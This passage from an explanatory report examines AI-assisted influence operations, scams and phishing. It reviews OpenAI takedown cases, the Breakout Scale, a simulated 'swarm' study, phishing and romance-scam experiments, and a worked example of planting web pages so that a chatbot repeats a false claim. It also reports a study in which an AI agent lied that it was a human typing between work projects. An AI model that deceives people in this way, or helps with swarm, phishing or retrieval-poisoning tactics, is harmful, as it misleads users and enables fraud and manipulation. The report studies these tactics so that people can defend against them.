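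Inventing residents is a form of astroturfing, the use of fake or paid voices to imitate spontaneous public support. It exploits people's habit of treating other people's opinions as evidence. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) argues that citizens follow peer norms more than evidence when they update their opinions. The habit is often sensible. If 21 residents each have a 60% chance of being right about whether a closure would hurt local shops, and they decide independently, the majority will be right about 83% of the time. If one operator writes all 21 opinions, the majority view reflects only what the operator wants.

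An operator can also fake authority, for example by inventing a professor of transport who favours closure. People can't check most of what they read, so they rely on signs that the writer knows the subject. One convincing fake expert may be enough, but creating one takes more work than creating a fake neighbour.

Flooding means publishing so much that a claim becomes familiar, or that people struggle to find anything else. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists repetition, familiarity and trust in the source among the things that can affect how people interpret a message. Flooding can also work without convincing anyone, because people look at only the first few things they find. The Chinese teams behind the operation against Takaichi claimed to have created dozens of copies of government critic Hui Bo's X account. When OpenAI searched X for his name in November 2025, the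 top results were impostors.

### Fake crowds

OpenAI called the campaign for the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev "Trolling Stone" because some of its accounts attacked the Argentine edition of Rolling Stone for an unflattering article about him. ChatGPT translated articles into Argentine Spanish and wrote the comments. People in several countries, including a contractor in Pakistan, ran six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. They had instructions to post 20 times a day from each fake account.

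Most of the comments appeared under the operation's own articles, where few real people would see them. Others appeared under Rolling Stone's posts about music. Under a post about a singer, somebody replied "eh????" to a comment about Rudnev.

The people linked to Rybar, the pro-Russian network, had a real audience. The six tweets described earlier came from a single prompt, and their views roughly tracked the accounts' follower counts. Six tweets are a small sample, but better writing is unlikely to explain why one got 57 views and another got over 150,000. OpenAI named the operation "Fish Food" because Rybar means "fisherman". The operation also supplied posts to four Telegram channels, and two of them quoted the other two as if they had found the posts independently.

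Fake crowds can also join an argument that real people are already having. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, both probably from China. One group, apparently run by employees of a private company that had provincial governments as clients, posed as Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills. They used ChatGPT to turn a regional newspaper's reporting on electricity prices into comic strips, and posted these alongside links to genuine news stories.

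The second group asked for cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy, and specified that the cartoons show President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for people who flood a platform with coordinated posts. Related accounts falsely complained that ChatGPT had leaked their data, though ChatGPT doesn't seem to have written those complaints.

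OpenAI has an interest in the matter, because the campaign targeted the company and the data centres it depends on. But it found no evidence that either group's posts spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Its findings therefore give no reason to think that China created American opposition to data centres, which many Americans were already worried about.

### Fake experts and institutions

Dr Manuel Godsin's byline appears on 53 online articles, many of them on African news sites. He supposedly has a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's national research database. His photograph also appears on an old profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

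A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, generated articles for the operation, and a manager sent back detailed edits in Russian. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, so OpenAI named the operation "No Bell". The user told ChatGPT that the proposal was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The user also asked for text without em-dashes, which some readers take as a sign of AI writing. Someone removed the dashes from one article before a Ghanaian site published it, which garbled a sentence.

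An Iranian operation invented seven journalists. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of their articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reported that the operators used ChatGPT to edit the articles and pitch them to editors. The operators presented one of the seven, Ervin B. Hoskins, as an American freelance writer, but Instagram's public account information gave his location as Iran.

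These articles drew authority from both the invented journalist and the outlet that published them. A reader who had never heard of Hoskins might still trust the site and assume that an editor had checked who he was.

The International Burke Institute claimed an address in Israel and a list of experts that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced the accounts promoting it to Russia. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The site attributed one, on migration, to an Australian professor of food science.

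The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts that led people to the articles and country reports, which ChatGPT had not written. It was instructed to hide any sign that the writer of the posts was Russian. Other parts of the operation were less careful. An article on the website called Germany's former "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light. A Telegram channel posing as an American news outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

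Another Russian operation ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, whose employees were real people in Latin America. As far as OpenAI could tell, they didn't know a Russian group was behind it. The operators seem to have controlled it through an invented woman named Mia Clark, so OpenAI called the operation "Dark Clark". The staff produced most of the original content. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

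Much of the operation consisted of tricking people directly. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators impersonated government officials and got schools to hold events that they could use as propaganda against Ukraine. AI could help with the letters and translation, but the schools still had to believe that the requests came from a real official.

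### Measuring how far an operation spreads

It is hard to know whether any of these operations succeeded. On 21 May 2016, the Internet Research Agency secretly organised two opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to protest against the centre, about 60 came to oppose them, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, recalls that he first considered this a success, but later realised he couldn't judge it without knowing what the Russians had wanted.

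Outsiders also can't easily measure changes in public opinion during an operation, or separate the operation's influence from that of everything else people hear. Nimmo therefore proposed measuring how far an operation's content spreads beyond the community where the operators first planted it. His Breakout Scale has six categories, and OpenAI uses it to rate the operations it disrupts.

| Category | How far the content spreads | Operations that OpenAI placed there |
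|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, without reaching new communities | Chinese-origin posts on data centres and tariffs |
| 2 | New communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching new communities | An Iranian network in early 2025 (low end) |
| 3 | New communities on several platforms | International Burke Institute (low end), Fish Food (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Trolling Stone and No Bell (both low end), the seven Iranian journalists |
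| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of these |

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a bigger audience. Trolling Stone outranks Fish Food because regional news outlets in Argentina published some of its articles, though OpenAI couldn't confirm how the outlets came to accept them. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. Fish Food reached far more people on social media, but OpenAI found no mainstream outlet that had picked it up.

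The scale also does not measure changed opinions. Nimmo points out that a politician may repeat an operation's claim in a debate and lose the argument. The scale works well for operations meant to go viral, but less well for others, according to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*. The harassment of Chinese dissidents, for example, can succeed if one person stops posting. A chatbot that persuaded thousands of voters in private conversations would probably stay in Category 1.

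Operations that use AI have reached higher categories on the scale since OpenAI began reporting on them. The Decoder reported that none of the networks in OpenAI's first such report, in 2024, got much real engagement. The Iranian network in Category 2 had an X account with 157 followers, and typical tweets from another Iranian operation got 150 to 350 views and no likes. By October 2026, OpenAI was reporting operations in Categories 4 and 5. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) described these as the first that the company considered high-impact.

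Better AI writing may have helped these operations. OpenAI says AI gave the operators more scale, efficiency, fluency and editorial ability, according to The Jerusalem Post. A fake journalist has a better chance with editors if the pitch is in good English. But Dark Clark, the highest-rated operation, used ChatGPT mostly for paperwork. The operations that reached Category 4 or 5 also had help from real editors, employees or officials, most of whom probably didn't know whom they were helping.

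These ratings cover only operations that OpenAI caught using its models. Some of its evidence about Dark Clark comes from what the operators told their superior, and they had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

### Compared with a troll farm

Before language models, bots could repeat slogans cheaply but were bad at conversation, so troll farms relied on paid staff. The Internet Research Agency's staff posted more than 9 million tweets between 2014 and 2017, more of them in Russian than in English.

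So far, AI seems to have changed what the staff do more than it has replaced them. The Chinese teams behind the Takaichi operation reportedly kept hundreds of staff while using AI models. Trolling Stone and No Bell both had managers who wrote instructions for the people using ChatGPT. None of the published cases describes a troll farm that dismissed its workers and let AI run the accounts.

Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) was an early attempt to estimate how much money propagandists could save by using language models. It compares paying someone to write posts with paying them to check a model's drafts. In an invented example, a worker earning $10 an hour could spend that hour either writing 10 posts or checking 50 drafts and finding 25 good enough to use.

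Cost of a handwritten post = $10 ÷ 10 = $1.00

Cost of a usable AI post = $10 ÷ (50 × 0.5) = $0.40

Computing adds very little to the cost of a short post. AI saves 60% here, and would still break even if only a fifth of the drafts were usable. With a current model, nearly all of them might be usable, which would lower the cost to about 20 cents a post. An operator who doesn't check the drafts pays almost nothing, but may publish the model's stray replies, as CopyCop did.

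At these prices, the 50,000 posts that the Chinese unit recorded would cost $50,000 to write by hand and $20,000 with AI at 40 cents each. That is a useful saving, but fewer than 150 of those posts got more than 300 shares or comments, so each post that attracted that much attention would still cost over $130 with AI. Campaigns also have to pay for more than writing. Rybar's people planned one campaign in Africa with an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, and their proposals included local agents and large events. A saving of $30,000 would be 5% of $600,000.

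AI helps small operations more than large ones because it can do the work of translators and native speakers they couldn't afford. Troll farm workers can use it to write in a second language without sounding like non-native speakers. Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, on a Russian-linked site that adopted AI writing, as evidence that propagandists can publish more without losing credibility. However, publishing more doesn't guarantee more readers.

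Language models also make some older detection methods less useful. Investigators often catch fake accounts because the accounts behave too much alike, for instance by posting the same words at the same time, but a language model can give every account its own phrasing. OpenAI could match the Rybar tweets to a single prompt because it had a record of the prompt, which nobody outside the company could see.

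But the operators gave themselves away in other ways. Platforms showed where their accounts were located, and the operators reused a stranger's photograph and registered six news pages within two days. Better writing doesn't fix these human mistakes. The people behind the data centre campaign knew this and, in a report on Facebook, planned to keep backup accounts and separate their accounts' activity so that the platform wouldn't notice the coordination.

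### The swarm argument

Schroeder and colleagues think AI will soon take over the work that these operators still do by hand. They warn of AI swarms, groups of AI-run personas that coordinate and adapt with little human direction. Each persona would keep its own identity and memory, and the group could work across several platforms.

Suppose the shopping centre that wants the high street closed set up such a swarm. Its personas would join the town's online groups months before the referendum. They would post mostly about everyday things, such as an allotment or bad knees, and each would remember what it had said. When they did bring up the high street, they would look less suspicious than new accounts that post about nothing else.

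The swarm would then adapt. Some personas would try the argument about slow buses and others the one about narrow pavements, and the rest would copy whichever got the better response. Troll farms can do this too, but Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms running millions of such tests and spreading the most effective arguments faster than people could.

At the same time, the swarm would map who talks to whom and infiltrate the groups that mattered. It would talk about safety in the cycling club and about footfall with shopkeepers. New movements often begin at the edges of a social network, so the swarm wouldn't need to win over the best-known people in town.

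Finally, the personas would create what Schroeder and colleagues call "synthetic consensus". Cyclists, parents and shopkeepers would seem to have decided independently to support closure, and the personas would like one another's posts so that the platform showed those posts to more people. A resident who had seen the same view in three unrelated groups would reasonably conclude that most of the town shared it. Once real residents began to repeat the view, some of the agreement would be genuine, and removing the fake accounts would no longer undo it.

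#### What has happened so far

Operators have already maintained persistent fake identities. The seven fake Iranian journalists kept publishing for 15 months. The team behind the data centre posts wanted Facebook personas with believable daily lives, and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. That is a step towards a swarm, but people still controlled the identities in both operations.

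In the cases investigators have seen, people adapted the operations, and did so slowly. The No Bell user's manager edited drafts, the operators attacking Takaichi switched to a hashtag in better Japanese, and the data centre team planned to test different topics and formats. OpenAI did not describe AI agents changing tactics by themselves in response to what real people did in any of these cases.

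Infiltration is older than language models; the Internet Research Agency used several platforms to target the Black Lives Matter movement from 2015 onward. The Zurich experiment on Reddit is the closest thing to a field test of infiltration with AI, but the researchers checked every comment and the accounts didn't work together.

Operators have tried to manufacture agreement, but it is still unknown whether a swarm of fake accounts can do it well enough to change what a community believes. Most of the fake crowds that OpenAI found drew little engagement from real people.

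#### Simulating a swarm

IO Factory, which Olejnik and colleagues released in August 2026, simulates an influence campaign on an artificial social network. Language models play both the ordinary users, called civilians, and the operators trying to influence them. Another model manages the operators, tracking the campaign's progress and sending them private instructions.

In the main experiments, 1,000 operators tried to influence 10,000 civilians. The researchers ran each experiment 13 times and compared each run with a matching one that had the same civilians but no operators.

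The campaign raised the civilians' trust in Russia and their support for eating insects by 0.13 points each on a 0–10 scale, compared with the runs without operators. In a separate experiment, it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. The researchers also ran the system with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators, but only to test whether it could handle that many.

These numbers are very weak evidence about real people, because the researchers decided in advance how opinions would move. When a simulated civilian saw a post, a language model judged the post's relevance, direction and persuasiveness. A formula multiplied the persuasiveness by the civilian's trust in the source, a weight for repetition and several other factors to determine how far the civilian's opinion moved. If the model finds the campaign's posts relevant and persuasive, the formula will usually move opinion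 the way the campaign wants. Changing how quickly civilians update would make the effect bigger or smaller.

The simulated operators also had an advantage few real ones have, with one operator for every ten civilians and recorded interactions with about half the civilians. Olejnik and colleagues don't claim to have estimated how persuasive such a campaign would be in reality. But their system shows that language models can carry out a long campaign in stages, from studying the audience to revising the message, at least when the platform is artificial and nobody is trying to ban them. Three of the researchers, including Schroeder, also worked on the *Science* article that warned about swarms, so the simulation isn't independent support for that warning.

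#### What remains a prediction

Schroeder and colleagues predict that AI swarms could slowly change a community's language and identity, and harass critics until they leave public life. They also fear that swarms could spread so much doubt about courts and electoral commissions that people would accept a postponed election. They present these harms as conditional and mention possible limits, such as people moving to smaller groups or relying more on outlets they trust. Platforms also have a reason to act if fake users drive real ones away, though fake activity can raise the engagement figures platforms use to sell advertising.

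Schroeder and colleagues compare AI swarms with the Internet Research Agency's operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They see this as an example of the limits of human labour, which AI could overcome. But the figures are at least as much evidence of a lack of audience. A thousand new accounts that write well and follow one another still have no outside readers. The operations in the 2026 cases reached an audience through accounts that already had followers, through editors, or through employees who thought their jobs were real.

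A swarm of AI personas would have to earn its audience, but it might be able to do so over time. This is the strongest part of the argument, because an AI persona can chat about allotments for a year at almost no cost, whereas a troll farm would have to pay someone to do it. The tactic would probably work first in small groups. A thousand extra voices hardly change a national debate with millions of participants, but 40 personas would be the majority in a town group where 30 people regularly post.

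## Impersonation, fraud and the recruitment of individuals

A campaign that fakes public agreement has to mislead many people, whereas a fraudster needs only a few victims. Someone trying to break into a company's computers may need only one employee's password.

Suppose an attacker emails a harmful link to 20 employees, who decide independently whether to click on it. If each has a 4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one of them does is:

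1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56%

If more convincing emails give each of the 20 employees a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks rises to 88%. The average effect of a message matters less here than in a political campaign, because only the most trusting person on the list has to respond.

### From an advertisement to a payment

OpenAI's investigators divide scams into three stages, which they call the ping, the zing and the sting. The ping is the first contact, such as a text message or a reply to a post about golf. In the zing, the scammer stirs up a strong emotion, such as attraction, greed or fear of a legal threat, to make the target easier to manipulate. The sting is the demand for money.

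"Date Bait" is OpenAI's name for a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram with a promotional code.

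On Telegram, automated replies and human workers using ChatGPT shared the role of receptionist. The messages became more romantic and sexual, and the receptionist invited the man to join a dating platform. There he saw profiles of "available girls" and a stream of AI-written announcements congratulating fictitious clients on their prizes. A different scam network, also probably in Cambodia, created a fake crowd in group chats, where a new arrival would find half a dozen accounts already in "conversation". OpenAI discovered this when the scammers texted one of its investigators.

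Once the man trusted the receptionist, a human "mentor" took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete a series of paid "tasks", each more expensive than the last. For one task he might put down a deposit on a hotel room, and for another he might buy VIP status or pay to back one of the women in a contest. Every payment gave him a reason to make another, because stopping meant accepting that he had lost the earlier money.

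The scammers called the last and largest demand the "kill". In one letter, they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah (about $1,200) to correct an invented data-processing error. OpenAI's report gives the amount as $12,000, apparently by mistake. When a victim had sent as much as he could, the scammers blocked him.

OpenAI estimates the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. Workers had to give their supervisors daily reports with an estimated "kill" value for each victim, so they had a reason to sound optimistic.

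Other scammers using ChatGPT have had many failures. In an earlier romance scam that OpenAI investigated, some targets recognised the fraud and said so, others told the scammers to leave them alone, and some of the scammers' social media posts got no response. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was an important reason that Date Bait found victims. The scammers used AI to write the advertisements but still had to pay for people to see them.

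### Borrowed authority and borrowed faces

In an operation that OpenAI named "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers and offered to recover money that victims had lost to earlier scams. They relied on trust in the legal system, inventing at least six law firms and impersonating real attorneys. A website linked to the scam imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where Americans report online fraud. The scammers told victims that the International Criminal Court was supervising their work and that they would charge nothing until they had recovered all the money. They then demanded a 15% "service fee" before they would release the money. Bogus confidentiality agreements discouraged victims from seeking outside advice.

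The FBI warned that this scam targeted vulnerable people, especially the elderly. Recovery scams overall, with or without AI, led to more than 10,500 complaints and an estimated $1.4 billion in losses in 2025, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

A fraudster can also exploit one particular person's authority by impersonating them. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, seemingly from the company's chief financial officer, about a secret transaction he had to carry out. He was suspicious at first (Fortune, 2024), but then he joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, synthetic imitations of real people's faces and voices.

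After the call, he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. The transfers totalled 200 million Hong Kong dollars ($25.6 million). The written message alone hadn't convinced him, but the call gave him what would normally have been excellent evidence, because he could see and hear people he recognised, who all seemed to know about the transaction.

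Hong Kong police said they had never before seen criminals use a fake video conference in this way. Face-swapping has since become routine in some criminal businesses. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, and traffickers had forced many of them into the job. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 people about AI, and at least three-quarters described uses such as brief video calls in which a scammer appeared with somebody else's face to "prove" an identity.

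Imitation voices have also improved. A fraudster can now connect a language model to a synthetic voice and a telephone line, and the system can respond to whatever the victim says. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a research system of this kind that got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates in controlled experiments.

### What the loss figures count

People reported losing $20.877 billion to online crime in 2025, in more than a million complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The FBI's annual report had a separate section on AI for the first time. It covered 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of all reported losses.

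Investment fraud made up $632 million of that $893 million. People who complained to IC3 lost $8.6 billion to investment fraud altogether, so the AI-related share was about 7%, based on figures in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. IC3 also lists losses of $3 billion to business email compromise (in which criminals typically pose as a boss or supplier to obtain a payment), $929 million to romance and confidence fraud, and $797.9 million to government impersonation. Those three totals include fraud with and without AI.

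The FBI can separate AI-related fraud from other fraud only roughly, because it counts complaints that refer to AI and victims often can't tell whether AI was used. A man who lost money to Klub Romantis, for example, had no way of knowing that his mentor was using ChatGPT to write messages. The FBI acknowledges that the true figures for AI-related fraud may be higher.

A complaint that mentions AI also doesn't show that the fraud would have failed without it. A scammer who uses an AI-generated portrait could have stolen a real photograph instead. The $893 million is a reasonable minimum for reported losses in which victims noticed or suspected AI, but it doesn't measure how much more money criminals have taken because of AI. Experiments that compare AI with people at the same task provide better evidence of that.

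### Phishing by hand and by machine

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information such as a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned the participants to four groups of about 25.

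In an experiment with four groups, one received an adapted piece of ordinary spam, and another received an email written by human experts, which offered research jobs and gave an invented deadline. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and then composed an email. A human could correct the tool's work for only one of these two groups. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

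*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested personalized phishing emails on 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, Germany, during compulsory security training. The system used small open-weight models running on a single graphics processor. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote personalized emails to 100 employees, spending five minutes on research and two minutes on writing for each.

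| Type of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 12% | 4% |
| Generic, written by AI | not tested | 4% |
| Targeted, written by a person | 54% | 24% |
| Targeted, written by AI | 54% | 10% |
| Targeted, written by AI with human corrections | 56% | not tested |

The AI and the human experts both had a rate of 54% in the first study, but the groups were so small that the true rates could plausibly differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also sent the same email to everyone in their group, while the AI wrote a new one for each person. An expert with half an hour for each target might have done better.

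In the German study, the human's emails clearly did better than the AI's. The AI emails might have done better with a larger model, and in a small trial ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the researchers' local models. The click rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the German employees knew a phishing exercise was coming and the American participants did not.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably exaggerates its effect. Personalised emails went only to employees with public information online, while most generic emails went to employees without any. Some employees with public information received generic emails, and they clicked on about 7% of those written by AI and 5% of those written by a person. Among employees with public information, personalisation raised the click rate by about half compared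 with generic emails written by AI, and doubled it compared with those written by a person.

More personal information didn't make the emails more effective. Employees with the longest profiles clicked about 6% of the time, compared with 12% to 13% for everyone else who received a personalised AI email. The models used fewer concrete details and tended to go off topic when they had more material to choose from. People with a lot of information online may also be more careful with strangers' emails. The result fits the small benefit of personalisation in political conversations.

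Even so, a criminal with a long list of targets would choose the AI. The security researcher took 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails, which got 24 clicks. At about 45 seconds per email, the AI system could write around 930 in that time. If its emails got the same click rate as they did in the experiment, that would mean more than 90 clicks for less than $30. A criminal who needs one particular finance director to respond might still prefer a human writer.

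Using an economic model rather than data on criminals' earnings, Heiding and colleagues calculate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when the audience is large. Neither experiment tracked what people did after clicking, and a real attacker still has to get a password or a payment from them.

### A week of messages

Romance scams depend on trust built over weeks. Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could build such trust by asking 22 volunteers to each exchange messages with two new acquaintances for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. The volunteers believed both acquaintances were people, but one was an AI agent. It ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, with software that added pauses and typing mistakes to its replies.

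The human partners and the AI followed similar plans, based on real scammers' training material, though the conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, both asked the volunteers to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The volunteers reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

One volunteer suspected that a new friend was using AI and asked him about it. The AI replied that it was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed it. Another volunteer praised the AI as a very good listener. The AI's friendliness and constant availability may have mattered more than any clever tactic.

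The human partners were weak competition, however. They were university employees who had six hours of training and did the job as part of their normal work. Real scammers have months of practice, and many face violence if they miss their targets. The AI and the humans also recommended different apps for different reasons, so the apps may account for some of the gap.

Installing an app during a university study is much less risky than sending savings to a stranger. The experiment also began with people who had agreed to talk, and 10 of the 32 participants dropped out. The study is good evidence that an AI can pass as a friend for a week, but it does little to show that an AI would take more money than a professional scammer.

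When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which one. Gressel and colleagues suggest that the volunteers reinterpreted odd moments once they knew an AI was involved, as fraud victims often do. If so, they had explained away the clues during the week because they had no strong reason to doubt their friend.

### Reaching a system through a person

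The Arup fraudsters didn't need to break into the company's computers to obtain $25.6 million, because they deceived an employee who could already make the payments. A spokesperson told CNN that nobody had compromised Arup's internal systems, according to KEYT, an American television station.

The same approach also works for obtaining things other than money. An insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's buildings, information or machines. An outsider who can't get past the organisation's security may be able to trick an insider into opening a file, or pay one to copy it. The council employee who writes the instructions for the town's chatbot would be a valuable insider for the shopping centre.

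Unlike a fraud victim, a recruit usually receives something and may come to understand what is going on. Recruiters therefore have a reason to start with a harmless-looking request, such as for paid advice on a subject the person knows well. The target can accept it without feeling like a traitor, and may then find the next request harder to refuse.

OpenAI suspects this was the aim of "Silver Lining Playbook", its name for a likely Chinese operation that drafted consulting offers to American officials and policy analysts. The users wrote the emails in the name of Nimbus Hub Consulting, a Hong Kong company with a website and LinkedIn profiles for its staff. But they wrote to ChatGPT in the simplified characters used in mainland China, not the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong, and mostly worked mainland office hours.

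The draft emails flattered recipients about their government experience, promised good pay and gave few details about the work. In one case, a user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile so that ChatGPT could refer to that person's career. The emails tried to move recipients quickly to a video call. One user also asked for help installing live face-swapping software, which could have let an operator appear on such a call as someone else.

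ChatGPT made the English fluent and the flattery specific, but there is no evidence that the operation recruited anyone. OpenAI couldn't establish whether the users sent the emails or whether any recipients replied. Several governments have warned that foreign intelligence services pose as consulting firms to approach current and former officials, so the method is real. But neither this case nor the phishing and romance experiments show whether AI makes it more successful, since the experiments didn't test whether people would betray an employer.

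An attacker who controls one employee's account can use it to approach others. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails that appeared to be internal on about 9,000 employees of an educational organisation. When the sender seemed to be the recipient's supervisor, AI-written emails did about as well as human-written ones, and the supervisor's name gave people a reason to comply with either.

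Attackers can also try to become insiders. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report covers deceptive employment schemes, in which applicants typically use false identities to get hired.

### Which limits AI loosens

Human fraudsters have always needed a lot of labour. Gressel and colleagues mapped one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff and found 87% of them worked on first contact and building trust. Most of that work is typing messages from a script, which a language model can do.

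Scam companies have adopted AI but still rely on human workers. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked said they used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a reply, or asked it to polish a reply they had written. But none described a company that had fully automated the process of building trust. They said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to a model.

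That was in 2024 and 2025, and the price of AI has been falling. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely Cambodian, that was still advertising for human "chatters" and offering them flights, meals and visas. Its members also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and some of their conversations mentioned escape attempts.

AI has done more to remove the language barrier, so scam workers and their victims no longer need to share a language. Workers who speak no Spanish or Arabic can now write to victims fluently in both, and the Date Bait scammers used ChatGPT so that Chinese-speaking supervisors could manage Indonesian-speaking staff.

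AI could make scams most harmful by removing the limit on how long scammers can spend on each target. Because each conversation takes so much work, scam companies find out early how rich, lonely and trusting a target is, and drop anyone who seems unpromising. If AI did almost all of this work, they could write for months to a sceptical person, or to someone with only a few hundred dollars. Nobody has yet documented a company doing this on a large scale, but it follows from how they choose victims now.

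Scammers still have to reach their targets, and the last stage of a scam still depends on people. Across all 145 interviews, insiders said that senior specialists took over to extract large sums. A mistake at that point can waste weeks of preparation, and companies didn't want to leave that stage to a machine.

Fraudsters also have to move the money. The Arup fraudsters needed five bank accounts that could receive 200 million Hong Kong dollars, and a way to get the money out before anyone froze it. Romance scammers mostly use cryptocurrency, and Gressel and colleagues report that criminals laundered more than $75 billion of it through scam-linked accounts in four years. Criminals are clearly good at this, but they depend on accomplices, accounts and exchanges that a language model can't replace. A bank that delays a payment or checks who owns an account can therefore still stop a fraud after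 the victim has been deceived.

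## Influencing people through the AI systems they consult

Manipulators who can change a chatbot's answers avoid much of the work that fraudsters must do to find victims and earn their trust. A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate, for example, has started the conversation and may already trust the answer. Outsiders can influence answers by publishing material that the chatbot finds when it searches the web or that developers later use to train a model. The system's owner can do so more directly, by giving the chatbot hidden instructions or slanting its training.

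### How a planted claim becomes an answer

Many chatbots search the web before they answer. The system retrieves pages that match the user's question and adds them to the prompt, with an instruction to base the answer on them (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as Search Engines*).

Suppose the shopping centre wants residents to believe that traffic is about to make the high street's old sewer collapse. The claim could reach them like this:

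1. The shopping centre sets up a website that looks like a local newspaper, publishes a story about an engineer's secret report on the sewer, and copies it to a few other sites.
2. A resident hears the rumour and asks a chatbot whether the sewer is safe.
3. The chatbot searches for pages about the sewer. The council has never published anything about it, so the only close matches are the planted stories.
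4. The model summarises those stories, and the resident reads that, according to local reports, the sewer could collapse within a year.

The trick works because the sewer is a data void, a topic with little reliable material, so the chatbot's answer relies on planted claims. If the resident had asked whether closing streets to cars reduces pollution, the chatbot would have found plenty of research, and a few fake pages would have had little effect. Breaking news creates data voids too, because reporters need time to find out what happened.

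An ordinary search would at least have shown the resident that the story came from a few unfamiliar websites, but a chatbot can turn the same thin evidence into a confident paragraph. Its links don't always help. Researchers at Washington University in St Louis found that the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, didn't support about one in nine of their factual claims, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

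Getting a claim into training data is slower and less certain. The manipulator has to wait for a new model, developers may filter the material out, and the claim competes with everything else written on the subject. But a model that has learned the claim can repeat it without searching, so there may be no link to show where it came from.

Governments that control their country's media may influence models in this way without trying to. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. This is consistent with models learning from state-controlled media, although the language of a question may also affect answers for other reasons.

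### The Talarico video

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted a video in which a man said that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, had sexually assaulted him at a San Antonio middle school in 2012. Some of the background was true, since Talarico had taught at the school and a real Zyon Lewis had been his pupil.

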